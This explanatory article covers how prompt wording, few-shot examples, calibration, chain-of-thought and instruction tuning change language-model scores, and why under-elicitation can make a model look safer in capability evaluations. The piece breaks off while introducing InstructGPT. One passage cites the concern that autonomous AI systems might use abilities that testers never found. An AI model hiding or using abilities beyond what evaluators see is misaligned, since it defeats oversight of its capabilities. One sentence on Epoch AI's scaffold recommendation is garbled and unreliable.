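# How Instruction Tuning and Prompt Sensitivity Affect Eliciting Capabilities from Language Models

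## What does it mean to elicit a capability, and why can one model get many scores?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The same model can do well or badly at a task depending on how people ask. Elicitation is any effort to get a trained model to show an ability, such as rewording the request, adding solved examples, supplying tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, or training the model a little further. Elicitation matters most in capability evaluations, the tests companies and governments use to try to find out what a model can do before they decide how to release it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or just that the testers asked badly.

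Until about 2021, language models showed many of their abilities only when given carefully designed prompts. Developers then began training models on instructions and desired answers, which made them much less dependent on such prompts, though researchers still disagree about how much less.

### The basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the user's text, called the prompt, roughly as similar documents would continue. This often doesn't help the user. If the prompt is a single exam question, for example, the model may write another question instead of an answer.

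*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, by placing three solved programming problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex had the same knowledge of programming in both conditions, and only the text it had to continue was different.

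Testers usually insert each question into a prompt template, which is a fixed wording and layout. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction, while few-shot prompting also includes a few solved examples. Chain-of-thought prompting asks for written reasoning before the answer. This helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation and use the partial results it has written.

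Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with desired responses, so that the model carries out requests stated in plain words. Post-training covers all training after the first stage: instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When a model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, a program called a scaffold supplies its prompts and tools and runs the loop of actions.

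### Having an ability and showing it

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may still fail. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in cases like the first, so they doubt that a good score shows competence but accept a bad score as evidence that the model lacks it.

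Their best example of the neglected direction concerns grammar. One can show a model the sentences "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better one, or skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to judge the sentences explicitly and report its judgement as a digit, which is a separate skill. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and proposes treating these probabilities as the model's competence, if the word applies at all, and its prompted answers as its performance. This is sensible for grammar, but it is harder to see how it would work for repairing software, which takes a long series of actions and where success can't be measured by comparing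 a single pair of strings.

Researchers may also test the two sides of a comparison under different conditions. In one experiment, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

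### What goes into a score

For a fixed set of questions, a score depends on three things: the model *M*, the elicitation method *e* and the scoring rule *r*. Write it as

S(*M*, *e*, *r*).

The method *e* includes the template, the examples, the sampling settings, the tools, the scaffold and any fine-tuning. The template alone can be written in many ways. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat a prompting strategy as a function that turns a question into an input. One function turns the pair (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?", but any number of others could present the same pair. Testers use the rule *r* to turn outputs into marks, for instance by matching the exact answer, running the code, or asking an LLM judge (a second language model) whether the answer is right.

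Published results often leave *e* out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts on reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of thought before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether that reasoning was on or off.

Now let *B* be the set of elicitation methods that some stated budget of effort allows: so many hours of work, so much computing, this or that kind of access to the model. The capability of *M* on the test, for that budget, is the best score that any allowed method reaches:

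C(*M*, *B*) = the maximum of S(*M*, *e*, *r*) over all *e* in *B*.

Any single test uses one method from *B*, so its score cannot exceed the maximum over all methods in *B*. Therefore S(*M*, *e*, *r*) ≤ C(*M*, *B*), and every test score is a lower bound on the capability. The elicitation gap, C(*M*, *B*) − S(*M*, *e*, *r*), is the amount that better elicitation would have added to the score.

The definition has to include the budget. Without a limit, *B* would include training the model from scratch on the skill, and the maximum would depend more on the trainer's resources than on the model. The Codex paper instead counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, can make the model do it, as long as the technique draws out latent abilities and adds no new ones. That condition is hard to check in practice, while a stated budget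 at least lets two teams agree on what they are measuring.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average rather than a maximum. It counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A company choosing a model for its customers probably wants that average, because customers will word their requests in many different ways. Someone worried about misuse wants the maximum, because a determined person needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it.

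A score is not always a true lower bound on ability, because luck can push it above what the model would get on a second set of similar questions. Testers who try fifty templates and report the best score have partly selected for luck, so the usual fix is to choose the template on one set of questions and report the score on another. More seriously, a model can reach right answers without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin give the toy case of a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for 23 + 34. They also cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on questions built to defeat those shortcuts. They propose checking for this problem by varying the input, and a high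 score is firm evidence of the ability only after such checks. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

### One model, 100 questions, four scores

Suppose a team has a base model and 100 school chemistry questions, each with a short numerical answer that the model is unlikely to guess. The scoring rule accepts an output only if it consists of the correct number and unit and nothing else. The team asks the questions in four ways.

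| Way of asking | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The bare question | 12 |
| An instruction ("Answer with a number and its unit"), then the question | 38 |
| Five solved examples, then the question | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 other solved questions, then the question | 70 |

The score of 12 shows that the model can produce at least 12 of these answers, but almost nothing about the other 88. If the team reads the outputs, it will find that many are further exam questions, which a base model might well produce here. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to separate failures like these, where the model has an ability that the prompt did not elicit, from failures where the model lacks the ability, though reading the outputs is enough in easy cases.

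With the instruction, the score rises to 38. Suppose 14 more outputs contain the right answer inside a full sentence, which the strict rule rejects. An LLM judge would accept them, so changing *r* would raise the score to 52 with the same model, prompt and outputs.

The five examples show the model the length, form and kind of answer that the team wants, and the score reaches 61. This shows that the lower scores were due in large part to how the questions were asked. The model may still be able to answer the remaining 39 questions, and five different examples might have given a score of 55 or 66. The score is also somewhat imprecise because the test has only 100 questions, so a 95% confidence interval around a score near 60 extends about ten points either way.

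The score of 70 is the hardest to interpret. Fine-tuning on 500 solved questions may have corrected how the model answers or taught it some chemistry, or the extra nine points may be partly luck. The score is a rough estimate of what someone with the model's weights and 500 solved questions could get, but not of what a member of the public could get through a chat window.

If the budget allows only prompting and the strict rule applies, the best known score is 61 and the elicitation gap of the instruction prompt is 23 points. If the budget also covers fine-tuning, the gap is 32 points. Both gaps are minimums, because a fifth method might score higher.

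How widely scores spread varies a great deal between real models. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares four common prompt templates for GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions. One ends by asking for step-by-step thinking, another also specifies the format of the last line, and two don't ask for reasoning. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and sampling temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

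Newer results suggest that the scaffold's effect on a strong model's score can vary widely between tests. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on a test of general office-style tasks. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. On the programming test *RoadmapBench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% under one scaffold and 32.2% under another. A small gap between scaffolds on one test is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on other tests.

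### Ranking products and ruling abilities out

A shortfall in elicitation does limited harm when the purpose is to rank products. Suppose a rival to the invented model scores 30 with the instruction and 50 with five examples. The invented model wins either way, 38 to 30 or 61 to 50, so a buyer who saw only the instruction scores would still choose correctly. The ranking depends on the shortfall being similar for both models, and it can differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree in their rankings of the same models, and its reliability estimate ran from 0.151 on one web-browsing test to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Still, when a ranking is wrong, the result is usually that somebody buys the second-best product.

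Now suppose that the 100 questions test dangerous knowledge, and that a score of 55 or more obliges the developer to add safeguards before release. A team that uses only the instruction reports 38 and adds none, while a team that also tries five examples reports 61 and must add them. When two models are compared, their shortfalls can offset each other, but here there is only one model, and a shortfall always makes it look safer. Epoch AI recommends one standard scaffold for comparing models, but the leading agent products for assessing what frontier models can do.

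Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why this is a problem for safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments often assume that a model that does not show an ability in testing probably cannot use it to cause harm. In their historical example, the first result on a security test greatly understated GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw. The model first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

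Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. They are right if the set of methods is open-ended. Testers might be able to support an upper bound for a fixed budget, but they would have to search hard enough that nobody with the same resources would do much better. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this for misuse, where testers need only outdo the likely attackers, though they doubt that testers in 2024 met even that standard. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

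So testers should base the elicitation budget on the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that scales elicitation effort to the resources of the actors it is concerned about, and criticizes the policy for not specifying those resources. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that such actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It also reports research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Budgets also go out of date. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have elicited latent abilities from models long after their release, so a ceiling that testers set at launch may be too low a year later, even though the model has not changed.

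## Why did early language models need elaborate prompts?

A base model continues documents, so to get an answer from one, users had to write the start of a document in which that answer would come next. This was hard because many different documents can begin with the same words. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, give the example of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, would often continue with another French sentence, as if the French passage had not finished. Sometimes it printed blanks or underscores, as on a student worksheet. Starting a new line after the French helped, and so did changing the opening to "Translate this French sentence to English", but a second French sentence remained possible. They advised writing prompts that make every unwanted continuation implausible.

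The idea can be put as a simple formula. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the desired answer and *d* the kind of document that *x* might belong to. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = the sum over all *d* of P(*d* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *d*).

Suppose a model produces the right translation 90% of the time when it continues a prompt as a bilingual phrasebook, and never when it continues it as a French story. If the prompt leads to a phrasebook 30% of the time, the model translates correctly 27% of the time. A prompt that leads to a phrasebook 95% of the time raises this to about 86% without any change to the model.

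Here is one task in three forms, with a slash for each new line:

| Form | Prompt | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | What is the English for "Où est la gare ?" | An answer, or another vocabulary question |
| Document to complete | French: Où est la gare ? / English: | A translation |
| Few-shot prompt | French: Bonsoir. / English: Good evening. / French: Merci beaucoup. / English: Thank you very much. / French: Où est la gare ? / English: | A translation, on one line and in the same style |

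Reynolds and McDonell tested the document form on Curie, a version of GPT-3 with probably 13 billion weights. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's original format scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. The document form scored 33.3 without examples and 33.4 with ten. On the smaller Babbage model, however, the document form scored 23.5 without examples, slightly below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format scored with ten. These results show that examples can be unnecessary, but a test of one language pair can't show that they usually are.

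### What examples added to GPT-3's scores

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported the original GPT-3 results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They kept the largest version's 175 billion weights fixed and gave it an instruction alone, one solved example, or as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
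| TriviaQA (trivia questions), % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions), % correct | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |

On WebQuestions, adding solved examples to the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's score. The examples covered other subjects and couldn't supply the missing facts, so GPT-3 must have held most of those facts already. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. A zero-shot test alone would have underestimated GPT-3's factual knowledge by 27 points on WebQuestions but only 7 on TriviaQA, so testers could not have applied a standard correction to zero-shot scores.

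In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the input indicates that the passage ends there, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, with an arrow from each blank to the missing word. Given several examples of this format, GPT-3 improved by 10 points. With only one example, it did worse than on the ordinary zero-shot test, perhaps because one example was not enough to make the pattern recognisable. The smallest model did almost 20% worse with the new format even when it had several examples, so a prompt that brings out an ability in one model can hide it in another.

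### Why small changes moved the score

Few-shot prompts raised scores, but the scores were unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights two labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. With the negative review first, the model was right 88.5% of the time. Swapping the two reviews cut its accuracy to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

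"Calibrate Before Use" traced much of GPT-3's instability across prompts to three biases. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt (majority-label bias) and labels that appeared near its end (recency bias). Recency could outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in its training text (common-token bias). On a test with equal numbers of passages in 14 topic categories, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". These biases are to be expected in a program that predicts text, since text repeats itself and common words are usually the safer prediction.

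The biases mostly shift probability toward one answer, which makes them partly correctable. Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by replacing the new review with something that has no content, such as "N/A". With one prompt, whose last example was positive, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% likely to be positive, when it should have been 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability of that answer for the content-free input. If **p** lists the probabilities for the real input and **p**₀ those for the content-free one, the corrected scores are

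**q** = **Wp** + **b**, with **W** = diag(**p**₀)⁻¹ and **b** = 0,

and the answer with the highest score wins. The diagonal matrix **W** simply carries out the division.

Suppose GPT-3 rates a lukewarm review as 58% likely to be positive and 42% likely to be negative. Without calibration, the answer is positive. Calibration divides the first probability by 0.618 and the second by 0.382, which gives about 0.94 for positive and 1.10 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. In effect, this raises the threshold for calling a review positive from 50% to 61.8%.

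On AGNews, a test of sorting news stories by topic, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's four-example accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. With no examples, the calibrated 2.7-billion-weight model scored 63.2% on the same test, while the uncalibrated 175-billion-weight model scored only 43.9%. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, calibration slightly lowered the largest model's eight-example score, from 66.2% to 65.5%. Calibration changed only how testers turned probabilities into answers, leaving the model and examples the same. Where it helped, then, the low scores had come more from a badly placed threshold than from an inability to tell the categories apart.

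Calibration did not solve the problem of order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Calibration raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. They also found no rule for good orders. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-weight version. When they ranked the 24 orders by score, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

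Size helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across prompts, but it averaged 71.2% on separating subjective from objective sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Checking for order effects only on film reviews would have led to the wrong conclusion that large models no longer had the problem.

Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without any extra labelled data. The model writes its own practice inputs, and for each order they compute the entropy of its predicted labels,

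H = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ,

where *p*ᵥ is the share of inputs that receive label *v*. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1, and a 90–10 split has 0.47, so the method prefers the order with the even split. It improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms over eleven tasks, though it could mislead on a task where one label really is much more common. The problem has outlived these models: *Order Matters* (2025) also found that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

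### Did the model learn from the examples?

The order of four example reviews can decide whether a model does well or no better than chance, so the model probably doesn't simply learn the task from them. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks it had seen in training. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples often serve to locate a task the model already knows. Their strongest example is translation, because ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from.

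Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested what the examples in a prompt contribute by giving them random labels. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt, and six models up to the size of GPT-3. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. Random labels carry no information about which answer belongs with which input, so the models must have learned this in training.

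Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from other texts lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from a text. Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, worked about as well as no examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and how inputs and answers are laid out together.

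Min and colleagues themselves report that random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences, and they did not test tasks with free-form answers. Later work narrowed the random-label finding a good deal. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels was not consistent across settings. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), random labels usually make performance significantly worse when a model given correct labels does better than guessing. The drop is clearer in the model's probabilities than in its accuracy, which is a noisier measure.

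A stricter test flips every label, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive." A model that follows its examples should score well below chance against the true labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models hardly changed their answers and GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance, while the accuracy of large models from other families fell well below chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small models cannot follow flipped labels.

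*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results by separating task recognition, where the examples identify something the model can already do, from task learning, where the model picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. Recognition alone gave respectable scores, but only task learning improved with bigger models and more examples. Reynolds and McDonell therefore seem to have been mostly right about the models of their day but less right about later ones. When examples improve a small early model's score, the gain is probably almost all elicitation, but a large model may also have learned something from the prompt.

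### Instructions that did not need to make sense

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that the clarity of an instruction often made no difference, even though a clear instruction should be able to replace examples if they mostly identify a task. They wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some asked about something else ("is this a sports news?"), and some inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. GPT-3, with 16 solved examples in its prompt, did about equally well with all of these. It did clearly worse only when the template contained no extra text.

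The other models in the study learned from their examples by fine-tuning, so their results are weaker evidence about prompting alone. But they also showed that once a model had examples, proper instructions gave no significant advantage over irrelevant ones. T0++, an early instruction-tuned model, scored 78% without any examples when the template put "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%.

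The answer words mattered much more than the instruction. ALBERT, a small model, was trained on 32 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence follows and "no" meant that it does not than when the meanings were swapped. A misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as the answers often led to higher scores than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

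Webson and Pavlick took all this as evidence that models do not use instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) notes that this comparison rests partly on an assumption about how people would handle the same bad instructions. Whether or not that assumption holds, models of this period reacted strongly to details that a person would ignore, such as which label came last, and weakly to what the instruction asked for. Prompt writers therefore could not rely on clear writing and had to find what worked by trial and error. There was an early sign of change in T0++, the only model in Webson and Pavlick's study that did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind when given no examples.

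### One added sentence

Wording mattered a great deal when it changed what the model wrote before answering. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out its reasoning, which they then included in a second prompt to get the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems with several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. That result comes from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, but PaLM, a Google model without instruction tuning, also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1%.

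The tuned GPT-3 solved 33.8% of these problems when the prompt included eight solved examples that gave only the answers, and 93.0% when it included eight that also showed the reasoning. Before 2022, a careful tester using the usual few-shot method would have concluded that such a model could solve about a third of these problems.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 sentences in the same position. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had used earlier, scored 72.2%, and the shorter "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing. Unlike in Webson and Pavlick's experiments, the meaning of the added words mattered, probably because a sentence about reasoning leads the model to write out reasoning.

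Some of the apparent gains came from the phrase that asked for the final answer rather than from the added sentence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the added sentence, but it reached 54.3% without any reasoning when the researchers changed only the answer phrase. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the original 12.7% probably reflects outputs that were neither yes nor no. On MultiArith, the same change of phrase raised the score without reasoning only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the improvement from the added sentence was real there. Small models gained little or nothing from the technique, and the tuned GPT-3 got slightly worse on one test of common sense.

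### Prompts that flattered the model

The errors described so far mostly made models look weaker than they were. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that published few-shot results could also be too high. A prompt may contain only five solved examples, but researchers often chose its wording by comparing many prompts on a large set of other labelled examples. Perez and colleagues argue that the number of examples reported should include those as well.

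To measure how much this help mattered, they had nine models complete factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with five examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each type of fact. They then chose among the prompts using only those five examples. In one method, cross-validation, the tester hides one example, puts the other four in the prompt and checks how much probability the model gives to the hidden answer. The tester repeats this for each of the five examples and keeps the prompt with the best average.

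Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which the researchers identified using many more labelled examples. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve results in the smaller models where the researchers tried it.

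The objection applies to some of GPT-3's original scores, because Brown and colleagues used separate labelled data, where they had it, to choose how many examples to put in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell thought that clumsy formats had made GPT-3's zero-shot scores too low. Both complaints can be right, because the same results can underestimate what the model could do with a well-written request and overestimate what a user with only a few labelled examples would get from it.

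Whether the higher score is misleading depends on whom the test is meant to represent. For a small company with five labelled examples and no way to test prompts, it is too optimistic. For a capability evaluation, it may be the more relevant score, because someone misusing the model might have plenty of labelled data. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and count every labelled example they used to choose among them. Readers can then tell which situation a score describes.

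## How did instruction tuning reduce the need for elaborate prompts?

Prompts for a base model had to be written so that an answer was the most likely continuation. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer requests, so a plain request is usually enough to get an answer.

In early instruction tuning, researchers collected existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging whether film reviews are positive, and wrote instructions for each task in several wordings. They trained the model further on the resulting pairs of instructions and responses, then tested it on types of task they had left out of training, because a high score on types it had trained on might only reflect that practice.

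### One training example

Take the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response "Le chien court." Developers usually put one marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, another before the response to open the model's turn, and a third at the end. Training then uses the same next-token objective as before, called cross-entropy, but only the response tokens count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss in a form equivalent to

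*L* = −(1/*T*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(*r*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢ, the tokens of response *i* before *j*),

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th prompt, *r*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th token of its response, and *T* is the number of response tokens in the dataset. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the desired response.

Suppose a base model assigns these probabilities to the translation, treating each word as one token:

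| Next token | Probability | Loss (−log) |
|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| chien | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| court. | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| End marker | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average loss is 1.13, and more than 90% of it comes from the first word and the end marker. This invented model can already translate, so its French needs little training. Training mainly teaches the model to start an answer when it might otherwise have written another English sentence, and to stop once the answer is complete.

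The next examples may ask for a summary or a verdict on a film. Knowing the French for "dog" doesn't help with those, but treating the user's turn as a request helps with all of them, so training on the whole dataset strengthens that tendency. If *d* is again the kind of document a prompt might belong to, tuning raises P(*d* | *x*) for documents in which a request is followed by an answer. Few-shot examples had a similar effect, but only within the prompt that contained them. Tuning changes the weights, so the effect persists across prompts and a plain request is often enough.

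### FLAN and the tasks it had not practised

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested instruction tuning on LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For each type of task they tested, they trained a separate version of the tuned model, FLAN, without any datasets of that type.

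| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, BLEU | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions), % correct | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews), % correct | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| WebNLG (turning data into sentences), ROUGE-1 | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 |

On the first three tests, FLAN did about as well with an instruction as the base model did with examples, so tuning had replaced the examples almost exactly. On WebNLG, however, examples still added 18 points to FLAN's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help most when the output is long or complicated, because they show what form the output should take.

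The first column probably overstates the benefit of tuning somewhat, because the base model received prompts that other researchers had designed for GPT-3, without any changes. A careful prompt writer might have raised the base model's zero-shot scores, as Reynolds and McDonell did for GPT-3.

FLAN, given no examples, also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had no examples either, and on 10 when GPT-3 had them. Wei and colleagues chose the FLAN templates for these counts using labelled data where they had it, the kind of help Perez and colleagues warned about. GPT-3's original testers had also used labelled data to choose its prompts, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the scores themselves. In translation, FLAN beat GPT-3 without examples in all six language directions but usually lost to GPT-3 with examples.

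Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already resembled ordinary text prediction. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which involve completing a sentence. This makes sense if the main obstacle on other tasks was getting the model to treat the prompt as a request.

Wei and colleagues then varied the training:

- **Number of tasks.** Scores on unpractised tasks rose as they went from one type of training task to seven, with no sign of levelling off, though adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per type instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average.
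- **Model size.** Tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion weights but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse on unpractised tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.
- **Natural instructions.** The full method averaged 55.2 across four types of task. A model that trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, and one that trained and took its tests with only the name of the dataset averaged 47.0.

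The last result suggests that training on many tasks was not enough by itself. When training inputs contain no instructions, nothing indicates whether an English sentence should be translated or classified, so the model has no basis for connecting an instruction with what it should do.

### T0 and the number of wordings

A model can follow instructions on average and still do badly with some wordings. Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model, T0, had 11 billion weights and was built from T5, a Google model first trained to fill in missing words. They left four types of task out of T0's training and used them for testing. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 test datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

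For each test dataset, they reported T0's median score over many prompts and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores. Training with one prompt per dataset raised scores substantially over no such training but did not reliably narrow the range. They then added more prompts or more datasets:

| Change in training | Tests where the median rose | Tests where the range narrowed |
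|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 prompts per dataset | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 prompts per dataset | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 datasets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 datasets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on more tasks improved the model's performance, but training on more prompt wordings did more to make that performance consistent across prompts. Sometimes the range of scores widened because most prompts improved while a few stayed bad, which is hardly a worse outcome for a user. A narrow range can also be misleading. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 58.8% with one prompt. Its scores with nine others had a median of 53.0% and a range of only 1.3 points because it was close to guessing with all nine.

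Wei and colleagues, by contrast, compared 1, 4 and 10 templates per dataset for FLAN and found almost no effect on average scores. Sanh, Webson and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own prompts were more varied. One is written as if a Quora administrator were asking the model whether to merge two questions. They also found that tuning helped a model with only 3 billion weights, whereas it had made small FLAN models worse. They suggest that T5's original training to fill in missing words may explain the difference. Neither study tested these explanations. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes later methods that build on the idea of training on many wordings.

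Instructions can also lower T0's scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, its median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when the researchers removed the instructions.

### InstructGPT against a good prompt

FLAN and T0 were trained mostly on academic datasets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead used requests like those OpenAI's customers made. Their InstructGPT models started from GPT-3 and were trained in three stages.

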